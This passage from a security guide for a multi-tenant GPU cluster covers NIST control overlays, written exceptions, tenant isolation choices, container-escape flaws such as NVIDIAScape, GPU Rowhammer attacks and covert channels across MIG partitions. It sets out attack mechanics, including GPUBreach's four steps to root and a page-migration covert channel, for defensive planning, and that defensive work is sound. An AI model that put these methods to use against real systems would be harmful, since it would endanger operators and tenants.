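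None of the 61 entries deals with a model that answers requests from the public. NIST has started to fill this gap with a draft on AI data centres by Guo and Tomlinson, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes an analysis of where such centres differ from supercomputers. It also finds that under the draft, operators, tenants and model owners share responsibility for security, but most of the measures fall to operators. The final version may appear in contracts and procurement rules, as earlier NIST publications have, so a provider that signs a long contract now should expect customers to ask about it.

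### NIST's unfinished overlays for AI systems

A separate NIST project deals with AI models and the software around them. It began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. NIST renamed it COSIS in October 2026, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", because an executive order required federal agencies to change the term. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

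The project is late. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In an outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) proposed publishing drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June) and finishing the series in 2027 if resources allow. In late October the project's page still listed the January outline as its newest document. The volume for AI developers, probably the most useful for an organisation that trains its own models, is fourth in the planned order.

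The outline is about predictive AI, and its two worked cases, forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants, have little to do with GPU clusters. Some of its 11 sample controls are still useful. Under least privilege (AC-6), NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and each serving system its own identity, limited to the datasets, model files and computing resources it needs. Under RA-5, it suggests scanning for flaws at set intervals and after any significant change to a model or pipeline.

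The most valuable sample control is SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). It is missing from the moderate baseline, and therefore from the draft overlay for clusters. An organisation that adopted the draft unchanged would have no control aimed specifically at stopping someone from copying out its weights. In its outline, NIST applies SC-7(10) to models in use and suggests that the impact may be lower during training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent exfiltration. The example organisation should also apply it during training, because hundreds of copies of the weights then sit on storage that largely trusts every node.

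NIST assumes in the outline that the moderate baseline is already in place, though it invites objections to this. It also expects organisations to combine overlays, so the example organisation can start with the high-performance computing overlay and add the AI volumes as they appear, without redoing its list.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, before NIST's overlays. The matrix extends the association's older matrix for cloud services and has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Its main advantage over NIST's overlays is that it assigns controls to the parties in an AI service, such as the cloud provider, the model provider and the customer, which makes it a convenient questionnaire for a GPU cloud. Its objectives are general, however, so a team deciding about RDMA traffic or a job scheduler will get more help from NIST.

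### The resulting list

The table shows what the example organisation might decide about the controls that raise questions for a GPU cluster. The other baseline controls stay on the list unchanged.

| Control | Decision | Where and how |
|---|---|---|
| SI-2, patching | Keep in two zones, change in two | Normal deadline for access and management; a separate rule for computing and storage |
| IA-2(1) and IA-2(2), multi-factor login | Change | Once at entry, again for the management zone and for any change of identity |
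| CM-7(5), approved software only | Keep for serving and the control plane, change elsewhere | Users' own programs may run without special privileges |
| AU-2, logging | Change | Detailed on the 8 shared nodes, reduced on the 56 training nodes |
| SC-4, data left in shared hardware | Change | Clear GPUs between tenants, and add a rule for tenants on one GPU at the same time |
| SC-18, mobile code | Keep | Notebooks and imported model files |
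| CP-9, backup | Change | One checkpoint a day to separate storage |
| AC-10, number of open sessions | Add | A limit on notebooks and login sessions per user |
| SC-7(10), exfiltration | Add | All zones that hold weights or checkpoints |
| SC-8(1), encryption in transit | Keep, with an exception | Compute fabric between the training nodes only |

The last row calls for an exception, while other rows change the standard, because the reason behind it is temporary. Researchers will still write their own programs in five years, so the organisation changes its standard for them. The reason for not encrypting the network fabric applies only while the current network cards are in use, so the organisation grants an exception with an end date.

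### One exception, from request to expiry

Suppose the team that runs the training platform asks for permission to leave the compute fabric unencrypted. The security lead, who will decide, first asks for a measurement. The team trains for 500 steps with encryption and 500 without, on the same nodes with the same data. The organisation has already decided that a slowdown under 5% doesn't justify an exception. The measured slowdown is 15%, which would add about 48,000 GPU-hours to a 30-day run. If the hardware could not encrypt the fabric at all, the team would record that instead and include encryption in the requirements for the next purchase.

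The security lead then narrows the request, which originally covered the fabric on all 64 nodes. Each tenant on the 8 shared nodes fits on a single node and doesn't need the fabric between nodes, so those 8 nodes can be disconnected from it. The exception then covers one program that belongs to one tenant, which is a much easier risk to accept.

| Field | Entry in the exception record |
|---|---|
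| Requirement | SC-8(1): encrypt data in transit on internal connections |
| Scope | Compute fabric between the 56 training nodes. Storage, management and office traffic stay encrypted |
| Reason | Measured slowdown of 15% against a limit of 5%, with the test results attached |
| Compensating control | A private network with no route to any other; only registered training nodes connected; two named administrators for the switches; locked racks |
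| Remaining risk | Someone who controls a training node or a switch, or who taps a cable, can read the traffic |
| Owner | The executive responsible for the model |
| Expiry | 14 June 2027, six months after approval, or earlier if a second tenant joins the fabric or new network cards arrive |
| Evidence | Monthly export of switch settings, list of connected devices, and a failed attempt to reach the fabric from a login node |

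People tend to leave out the entry for remaining risk. A private network keeps outsiders away from the traffic but doesn't hide it from anyone already inside. The weights themselves may cross the fabric at every training step, depending on how the training software splits the model across the GPUs. The owner signs for this risk, so the owner should be someone who would answer for the loss of the model, not the platform team, which gains from the exception.

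The exception to the encryption requirement ends on 14 June unless it is renewed. The team either turns encryption on or submits a new request with a new measurement. The exception should not renew automatically, because it would then become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A reminder a month before the date leaves time for the test, which needs a gap between training runs.

The same fields work for smaller requests, such as a delayed patch on one node, though these don't need an executive's signature. They do need to be recorded in a single register, because two exceptions that each look harmless can together leave a gap. For instance, one team might reduce logging on the nodes where another has postponed a patch.

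### Draft policy clauses and test

> The platform team applies the moderate baseline of NIST SP 800-53, as adapted by SP 800-234, to every zone of the cluster. It records each control it changes, omits or adds, with the reason and the zones affected.

> Nobody may depart from a control on this list without a written exception. The exception includes the requirement, the reason for departing from it, the compensating control, the remaining risk, an owner outside the team requesting the exception, an expiry date no more than 12 months away, and evidence that the compensating control works. When the exception expires, the original requirement applies.

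To test the first clause, an assessor picks 20 controls at random and asks for the decision on each. Guo and colleagues advise using assessors who know high-performance systems. Someone used to office networks may accept "not applicable" too easily. The team passes if it can produce all 20 decisions and the settings on one machine in each affected zone match them.

For the second clause, the assessor compares the exception register with the running cluster. Every unencrypted connection, overdue patch or disabled log should have a current entry in the register. The assessor then tries to defeat one compensating control, for example by sending traffic from a login node to an address on the compute fabric. Any reply is a failure, and so is an expired exception whose original requirement is not back in force.

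## Choosing how tenants share GPUs, and why containers are not enough

SC-4 requires the example organisation to clear a GPU between users, but it doesn't specify which tenants may use the same GPU or server at the same time. Operators can let containers share a GPU, run each tenant in its own virtual machine, or give a tenant a whole server. Sharing more hardware leaves less of it idle but increases the damage one tenant can do to the others.

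### Sharing one GPU among containers

With time-slicing, programs take turns on a whole GPU. An administrator configures Kubernetes to present one GPU as, say, four "replicas", which Kubernetes assigns to different containers. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025), replicas have no memory or fault isolation from one another. The driver normally gives each program its own range of GPU addresses, so one program cannot simply read another's data. But nothing reserves memory for any program, so one can fill the GPU's memory and make the others fail.

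The GPU also divides its time equally among processes, not tenants, and a container can start any number of processes. A tenant running nine processes alongside another tenant's one gets about 90% of the time. NVIDIA's monitoring exporter can't link GPU use to individual containers in this mode, so the organisation would find it harder to spot a tenant using far more than its share.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time. A server process collects work from each program, or client, and passes it to the GPU. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes the clients' GPU addresses as fully isolated, but a fatal fault in one client stops every client on the same GPU. The fault can also stop clients on other GPUs. If client A crashes on GPU 0 and client B is using GPUs 0 and 1, client C has to stop too, even though it uses only GPU 1. MPS normally serves one user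 at a time, and the mode that admits several users removes the isolation between them.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) blame these spreading faults for the limited use of MPS in multi-tenant clusters, and have designed a version that isolates the most common ones, which involve memory. For now, Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* recommends MPS for cooperating workloads, which rules out tenants who distrust each other.

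Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip itself. Each partition has its own processors and share of memory and, according to NVIDIA, its own path through the memory system, including separate cache banks and memory controllers. If a program overloads or crashes its partition, the others keep running.

The partitions come in fixed sizes, which can waste capacity. According to NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*, an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold seven of the smallest, 10-gigabyte partitions, which leaves 10 gigabytes unused. Two 40-gigabyte partitions, each with three sevenths of the processors, leave one seventh idle. Giving one tenant four sevenths avoids that waste.

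As Red Hat notes, MIG partitions share the GPU driver, and containers that use them also share the host's kernel. MIG therefore protects a tenant from a neighbour who crashes or monopolises the GPU, but not from one who takes over the host.

### Adding a virtual machine or a whole node

Virtual GPUs (vGPUs) let several virtual machines share one GPU. Each machine has its own kernel and driver, and NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, a program on the hypervisor, divides the GPU among them. NVIDIA sells licences for two main kinds. Time-sliced vGPUs take turns on the processors, but each has exclusive use of its own memory, unlike containers that share a GPU by time-slicing. MIG-backed vGPUs each run on their own hardware partition. NVIDIA suggests time-sliced vGPUs where isolation requirements are not strict, and MIG-backed vGPUs for multi-tenancy.

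With passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine. The IOMMU then limits the GPU to that machine's part of main memory. Red Hat considers this the strongest way to isolate a GPU, but warns that GPUs in one node may still exchange data over the links between them unless the operator partitions those links.

An operator can also reserve a whole node for one tenant but continue to run the host operating system. With bare metal, the tenant runs the operating system too, which removes the hypervisor as a possible weak point but leaves the operator with more to clean before another tenant uses the node.

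| Arrangement | What tenants still share | Cost in utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing between containers | Kernel, driver, GPU memory, caches, processors in turn | Lowest; idle time goes to whoever needs it, minus some time lost in switching |
| MPS between containers | Kernel, driver, MPS server, caches, the effects of a crash | Low; small programs fill the GPU together |
| MIG between containers | Kernel, driver, the GPU's firmware | Moderate; neighbours can't borrow an idle partition |
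| Time-sliced vGPU | Hypervisor, Virtual GPU Manager, processors in turn | Moderate; each machine keeps its memory even when idle |
| MIG-backed vGPU | Hypervisor, Virtual GPU Manager, the GPU's firmware | As for MIG, plus the memory and processor time each virtual machine needs |
| Passthrough | Hypervisor, main processors, possibly the links between GPUs | High for small jobs; one tenant occupies each GPU |
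| Whole node | Cluster network, storage, control plane | Higher; one tenant occupies all eight GPUs |
| Bare metal | Cluster network, storage, provider's management systems | Highest; the node also stands empty during cleaning |

As the last two rows show, giving a tenant whole nodes protects it from neighbours on the same machine but does not protect the rest of the cluster from that tenant. A tenant that escapes from a container on its own node gains administrator access to a machine that the storage servers trust.

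### NVIDIAScape: how an image could take over the host

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit uses hooks to give a container access to a GPU when the container starts. These hooks run as root, with full administrator rights on the host, because they set up devices and files that the container must not control.

In 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that one of these hooks took its environment variables, the named settings a program inherits when it starts, from the container image. Whoever builds an image chooses its variables, which is harmless while only programs inside the container use them. But one standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra code library before doing anything else. The hook also started with the container's files as its working folder, so the variable could point to a library inside the image.

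Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes an attack that needed only a three-line build file and a malicious library. When the container started, the hook loaded the library with root privileges. This gave the attacker control of the host and the ability to steal or alter the data and models of every other tenant on that machine. MIG would not have stopped the attack, because it went through the host's software rather than across GPU partitions.

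Wiz won $30,000 for demonstrating the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*. On 15 July, NVIDIA announced a fix for the flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2025-23266 with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz published the method two days later, which left operators little time to install the fix. The Hacker News reported Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. In an assessment dated 18 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks but rated the possible technical impact as "total", according to the public vulnerability database GCVE.

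The flaw affected the toolkit up to version 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it. Accounts differ on the GPU Operator, the NVIDIA software that installs the toolkit on Kubernetes nodes. The Hacker News lists version 25.3.1 as the fix, while Wiz lists it as affected. Administrators should therefore check the toolkit version rather than rely on the GPU Operator version. Those who could not upgrade immediately could disable the faulty hook.

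Wiz advised against patching internet-facing machines first here, as security teams often do, because the attack arrives inside the image and the host needs no public address. An attacker only has to get someone to run the image, for example by tricking a developer or tampering with an image registry. On many GPU platforms, an attacker can upload the image as a customer.

For this kind of flaw, the organisation should rank machines by who chooses the images they run. Nodes that accept the outside customer's images come first, then nodes where researchers use images from public sites, and last nodes that run only images the organisation has built and checked. In the example cluster, the usual rule would put the login nodes ahead of the 8 shared nodes, even though the customer runs its own images on the shared nodes every day.

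The toolkit had a serious flaw before NVIDIAScape. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes CVE-2024-0132 as a race between a check and a use. After the toolkit checked a file path, a crafted image could change where the path led before the toolkit used it, which could give the container access to the host's files. That flaw also had a severity of 9.0. NVIDIA's fix was incomplete, and Wiz found a way around it, CVE-2025-23359, with a severity of 8.3, so even operators who had installed the first fix on the day it appeared needed a second one.

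### Escapes disclosed since NVIDIAScape

The toolkit has had more security problems since. Childs (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that an IBM researcher exploited it with a single bug in May and won $50,000. On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another race between a check and a use, with a severity score of 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed, with no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists the GPU Operator as affected up to version 26.3.1. Operators who can't update can only stop running untrusted images on the affected hosts or move those images into virtual machines.

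The GPU driver is another way into the host. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its drivers and related software. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187 (rated 8.8), could let an attacker run code and gain privileges, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, told its sites to update shared and multi-user GPU systems first. Containers on one host share the kernel and its GPU driver, even with MIG, so such a flaw could let one tenant reach the others.

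Ordinary container software has had escapes too. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three from 2025 in runC, which creates most containers. A single misplaced exclamation mark in the Linux kernel (CVE-2026-23111) let an ordinary user become root and escape from a container, according to Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota*. The maintainers fixed it in February 2026. A security company published a full technical account in June, which made any host still unpatched much easier to attack.

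### Whether containers can be the only barrier

Wiz concludes that operators should "assume a vulnerability" and put at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, between tenants. Even a well-made GPU container depends on the shared kernel and on a driver and privileged setup software from NVIDIA, and one serious flaw in any of these can let a tenant break out. New serious flaws have appeared every year, and an operator with long-running jobs can't always patch immediately.

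AI has strengthened this argument by making flaws faster to find and exploit. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by the autumn. The count overstates the danger, because the kernel's maintainers give a catalogue number to almost any bug that might affect security, and many of these bugs can't be reached from inside a container. More worryingly, Depthfirst claims that AI models can now write a working attack in a single attempt once someone discloses a flaw. If so, attackers need much less skill to exploit a disclosed flaw before operators patch it.

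Virtual machines limit what an attacker gains by escaping a container. Each tenant's toolkit and driver run inside its own virtual machine, so the toolkit flaws described above would give an attacker root only there. Reaching another tenant would require a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware. Virtual machines also let each tenant choose its own driver version, whereas tenants on a shared kernel must all use the same one.

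The case for sharing more closely rests mostly on cost. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes small models that need only 10 gigabytes of memory but occupy a whole GPU each, often using less than 10% of its computing power. Virtual machines require extra licences, memory and administrative work. Their isolation can also fail. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* records a successful attack across tenants on VMware's ESXi hypervisor, and Cybernews mentions four flaws that one researcher found in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. vGPUs add another weak point on the host, the Virtual GPU Manager. GCVE shows that the May driver flaw also affected this program, and *Security Bulletin* (2026), which reproduces NVIDIA's January notices, includes a flaw in it that a malicious virtual machine could trigger.

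These failures show that virtual machines need patching, but they don't make containers an equal substitute. A hypervisor offers far less code to attack than the whole Linux kernel. The prizes at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026 give a rough idea of the difference: $200,000 for the attack on ESXi against $50,000 for the one on NVIDIA's toolkit. (Prizes also reflect how widely people use a product, so they aren't a direct measure of difficulty.)

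Cost is a good reason to share GPUs, but not to share a kernel between tenants who distrust each other. MIG-backed vGPUs let several tenants share one GPU, each in its own virtual machine. Strict partitions need not waste much capacity. In NVIDIA's test of a voice assistant, two speech models shared a GPU while a language model had its own. MIG handled about 1.00 request per second per GPU, compared with about 0.76 for time-slicing. The language model was the bottleneck, so other workloads would give different figures.

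Passthrough leaves less NVIDIA software on the host than a vGPU does, so it is the better choice for a tenant who can keep a whole GPU busy. Cybernews reports advice to run untrusted workloads in microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly and give each container its own kernel. Not every microVM product can use a GPU, so the organisation should test GPU support before choosing one.

### From trust to a minimum boundary

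Trust here covers both whether a tenant might attack another on purpose and whether it might run hostile code by accident. An honest researcher who downloads a poisoned image is as dangerous to the host as a dishonest one. The table sets a minimum for each relationship, but where to draw the lines is a matter of judgement.

| Relationship between tenants | Minimum boundary | GPU sharing allowed |
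|---|---|---|
| Same project and same data | Containers | Any kind, including time-slicing and MPS |
| Colleagues on different projects, with data of similar sensitivity | Containers | Whole GPUs or MIG partitions |
| Colleagues, where one must not see the other's data | A virtual machine each | Passthrough or MIG-backed vGPU |
| Separate companies that run their own code | A virtual machine each, and never on a node that holds the operator's own weights | Passthrough; MIG-backed vGPU only if both companies agree in writing |
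| A tenant whose weights are worth a targeted attack, or who needs control of the host's operating system | A whole node | None |

Under the arrangement in the second row, an escape would expose one project's work to another. The managers of both projects should sign to accept that risk, because they would bear the loss. The fourth row lists whole GPUs as the preferred option partly because researchers have found ways to corrupt or observe another tenant's work on a shared chip.

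A node should follow the strictest row that applies to anyone on it. If one tenant has a virtual machine and another runs containers directly on the same host, an attacker who escapes a container controls both the host and the virtual machine. The containers on that node therefore have to run inside a virtual machine as well.

### The example cluster

The 56 training nodes are simple because they run one program for one tenant and already count as whole nodes. Suppose that on the other 8, teams A and B work with public data and team C works with personal data that A and B must not see.

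| Tenant | Nodes | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the organisation's models | 4 | Whole nodes, each with its own copies of the models |
| Teams A and B | 1½ | Containers inside shared virtual machines; whole GPUs or MIG partitions for each team |
| Team C | ½ | A virtual machine with four GPUs passed through |
| Outside customer | 1 | A virtual machine with all eight GPUs passed through |
| Spare | 1 | Replaces a node during repairs, after cleaning |

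Teams A and B can still use their hardware fully. If their GPUs are H100s, seven researchers who each need a small GPU for a notebook can share one chip through MIG instead of occupying seven. Time-slicing is acceptable within a team because its members already share data. Team C's machine shares a node with one of the machines for A and B, so the operator has to separate the links between the two groups of four GPUs.

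The customer gets a virtual machine even though no other customer shares the node. The virtual machine keeps the customer off the host, where anyone with administrator rights could reach the BMC, the firmware and the cluster's shared storage. To protect that shared storage, the virtual machine should mount only storage that holds the customer's own files.

Reserving a node for the customer wastes little of the cluster's capacity. If the customer keeps three of the eight GPUs busy on average, the other five waste 120 GPU-hours a day, about 1% of the cluster's supply. The organisation can charge for the full node or, if both customers agree, offer a lower price for a smaller virtual machine on a node shared with another outside customer. It should not run its own serving jobs on the idle GPUs, because a single hypervisor flaw would then expose the weights.

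An organisation that rents its nodes should first find out whether they are bare metal or virtual machines. On bare metal, it can install a hypervisor. On managed Kubernetes, the nodes are often virtual machines already, so giving each tenant its own nodes may provide the boundary between them with no further work. The provider should confirm this in writing.

### Draft policy clauses and test

> Tenants who must not see one another's data may not share an operating system kernel. Each has its own virtual machine or physical node, in addition to any containers or GPU partitions.

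The asset register lists the minimum isolation boundary for each tenant. The scheduler rejects any job that would place a tenant behind a weaker one.

To test the first clause, an assessor starts a job for each tenant on the 8 shared nodes and reads the kernel's boot identifier from each job. Linux generates this random value at every boot, so containers that share a kernel show the same value, while separate virtual machines show different ones. The values for teams A and B may match, but any match that involves team C, the customer or the serving nodes is a failure.

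For the second clause, the assessor submits a job in the customer's name to a serving node, then asks for a time-sliced GPU that teams A and B would share. The scheduler should refuse both. Finally, to simulate an attacker who has escaped from a container, the assessor logs in to the customer's virtual machine as root and tries to open another tenant's files. The cluster passes if every attempt fails.

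## Memory corruption and information leaks on shared GPUs

Virtual machines and GPU partitions separate tenants only as well as the underlying hardware allows. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a program on some GPUs can change memory it isn't allowed to write to. They have also shown that a program can sometimes learn what neighbouring programs are doing by timing its own work. Software updates alone are unlikely to fix either problem, so operators have to decide which GPU models tenants may share and which hardware protections to require.

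### How Rowhammer works

GPU memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip must activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation makes cells in nearby rows leak a little charge. This is normally harmless because the chip recharges every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory in many workstation GPUs. But if a program activates a row often enough between recharges, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

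Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computers for more than a decade. Access controls don't stop it because they check which addresses a program uses, and the attacker reads only its own. The damage appears in an adjacent memory row, which may belong to another tenant or the driver.

Memory chips have a defence that tracks the most frequently read rows and recharges their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers also read decoy rows until it no longer tracks the rows used in the attack. They must still read those rows often enough to flip bits in neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUThor* that the weakest cells in four NVIDIA workstation cards flip after about 12,300 to 15,800 activations.

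### From damaged models to control of the host

In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used an attack called GPUHammer to flip bits in an NVIDIA GPU for the first time. They tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out, and produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte. The Hacker News reported that this was enough to cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%.

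A single bit flip can do so much damage because of how computers store weights. In the standard 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can overwhelm everything the model calculates from it. The program doesn't crash, so a serving endpoint could go on returning wrong answers until someone noticed.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, aimed at page tables instead of weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, and so determines what the program can reach. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as users' data. The attack has four steps:

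1. The attacker hammers its own memory to find a row where a useful bit flips.
2. It allocates and frees memory until the driver places one of the attacker's page tables in that row. A slight delay reveals when the driver has created a new block of tables.
3. It hammers the neighbouring rows. The flip changes an address in the table so that it points to a second page table, which the attacker has steered into position.
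4. The attacker can now rewrite its own page table and reach all of the GPU's memory.

With this access, the team copied secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and weights from a language model. They also changed one instruction in a mathematics library, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

Lin and colleagues then took over the host. The IOMMU limits the GPU to certain areas of main memory, but some of these areas hold data that the driver trusts. By corrupting that data, they made the driver write where it shouldn't in the Linux kernel, and gained root. The IOMMU was on and working correctly, but it didn't stop the attack because the GPU wrote only where it had permission. The attack needs no second tenant, so a container with a GPU to itself could also take over the host.

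Two other groups' attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also gained root access through page tables in 2026, but only with the IOMMU off. GDDRHammer hammers the rows on both sides of its target and produced far more bit flips than the other early attacks. GeForge opened a root shell on the host of an RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

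| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Result | Shown with IOMMU on | Shown with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged models | Does not involve the host | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root on the host | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Root on the host | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes, root on the host | Yes | Yes |

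Manufacturers responded to GPUHammer by recommending error-correcting code (ECC). According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA told customers to make sure system-level ECC was on across its workstation and data-centre products. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) also points to ECC as protection for the company's GDDR6 cards. ECC stopped the first four attacks in the table, but many operators leave it off. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that disable it by default on A6000 and A4000 cards. On these cards, ECC takes about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

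### Why error correction did not stop GPUThor

ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can detect corruption. For example, suppose a code stores every bit four times, so that only 0000 and 1111 are valid. If one bit of 0000 flips, the result is 0001, which is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the hardware restores 0000. If two bits flip, the result is 0011, which is equally far from both valid patterns, so the hardware can report an error but can't repair it. If three bits flip, the result is 0111, which is closer to 1111, so the hardware wrongly changes it to 1111.

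Real codes use far fewer extra bits but have similar limits. GPUThor's tests suggest that NVIDIA uses one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. ECC therefore protects against Rowhammer only if two or three flips almost never fall within the same 16 bytes.

GPUThor made that much more likely by hammering the rows next to the target more often. Earlier attacks read those rows only about as often as the decoy rows, because the GPU merges repeated requests from the same group of threads. Lin and colleagues prevented the merging by spreading the requests over different groups. They also found that the chip's defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals. GPUThor achieves about 110,000 useful activations in each 32-millisecond window, 6.6 times as many as GPUHammer. GPUHammer's rate of about 17,000 was barely more than the weakest cells need, which probably explains why it found so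 few flips.

With ECC off, GPUThor produced about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The samples included 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16 bytes, most of them on the A5000. GPUThor cut the time to escalate privileges on an A6000 from almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method to about one minute.

The team could test ECC only on its own A6000, because the provider of the other cards didn't let customers enable ECC. Hammering four sections of the A6000's memory caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the GPU. If a cloud node takes 18 minutes to recover, a continuous attack would make it unavailable nearly a quarter of the time. After nine such errors in one section, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported that it qualified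 for replacement. A hostile tenant could therefore get a healthy card taken out of service.

The researchers also gained root with ECC on. They found one triple bit flip that ECC miscorrected without stopping the program, which gave them root even with the IOMMU on. The hardware detected double flips but let the attacker's program run for about another 10 milliseconds, and the program needed less than one to give itself root. The double-flip attack worked only with the IOMMU off.

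ECC is still worth having because it slows the attack. Finding usable flips without causing crashes took about four days on the A6000, although the final step took under two minutes. The GPU counts the errors it corrects during the search, so an operator who watches the counter may notice the attack. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so a steady reading doesn't prove that the attack has stopped. Attackers may also be better prepared now than in the summer, since The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the exploit code.

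### Which GPUs the evidence covers

Every successful Rowhammer attack on a GPU so far has been on a workstation or consumer card with GDDR6 memory. Large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on the HBM of such a GPU. GPUHammer reports no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor reports none on an A30, which also has HBM. GPUThor also failed on the A10, L4 and L40, on the newer Ada workstation cards and on two gaming GPUs.

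These failures are only weak evidence of safety. The GPUThor team tested one gigabyte on each of these GPUs, using patterns it had developed for other cards. On the team's A6000, GPUHammer's method produced 22 flips and GPUThor's produced 57,247 in the same sections of memory, so a card that looks nearly immune to one method can be very vulnerable to another. HBM is not inherently immune either, since researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips in the laboratory, outside a GPU. Lin and colleagues argue that an A100 would contain crashes better than an A6000 but would still miss triple flips. This has not been demonstrated, because nobody has produced such flips on an A100.

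NVIDIA's latest advice is Security Notice 5873, from August 2026. According to OSG's summary for the sites it supports, the main recommendations are to turn on ECC, turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, use data-centre products where security matters more, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how tenants share GPUs. A new driver alone doesn't fully solve the problem. Scanners that look for catalogued flaws may also miss GPUThor because it has no CVE number.

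According to OSG, NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. "Limit" is more accurate than "block", because both GPUBreach and GPUThor's triple flip gained root access with the IOMMU enabled.

A virtual machine with its own GPU should contain these attacks better. As with the toolkit flaws, the attacker should gain root only inside the virtual machine, and the GPU's memory holds no other tenant's data. GPUThor describes cloud tests run inside rented virtual machines and does not report an escape from them.

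### Leaks across MIG partitions

In a side-channel attack, a spy changes nothing but infers what a neighbour is doing from the neighbour's effect on something they share, such as a cache. A covert channel uses the same effect deliberately to pass messages between two programs that shouldn't be able to communicate. It needs hostile code on both sides, for example a poisoned library in one tenant's software and a neighbour's program that listens for the message.

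In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found both kinds of channel between MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an ARM processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GH200 speeds up programs by moving data that the GPU reads often from main memory to GPU memory. Hardware counters count the GPU's reads of each two-megabyte region of main memory. When a region's count reaches 256, the counter signals the driver, which moves the 64-kilobyte page that the GPU read last.

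The GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and all MIG partitions share them. To receive a bit, a program reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, waits briefly and then makes the remaining reads. If the page moves, the bit is 0. To send a 1, the other program reads enough memory to push the receiver's counter out of its set, so the count restarts and the page does not move. This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. A similar channel using delays in the shared driver reached 8,100 bits per second but worked in only about half of the runs.

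At 8,500 bits per second, the covert channel would take more than four years to copy the example organisation's 140-gigabyte model. It would take about 30 milliseconds to send a 256-bit encryption key, or a little longer with repeats to correct errors. The channel is therefore a serious threat to the key that decrypts the weights, though it is too slow to copy the weights themselves.

The side channel works without help from the victim. A spy could tell which of 20 language models its neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy, by timing the movement of its own pages. Accuracy fell to 72% when the team trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. The spy could also estimate the number of tokens (pieces of text) in a prompt and its answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. That test used 20 prompts and one small model that handled a single request at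 a time, so estimates on a busy server would probably be worse.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the connection between the GH200's CPU and GPU. The researchers reply that their attacks don't require shared NVLink, because tenants can interfere with one another through the driver.

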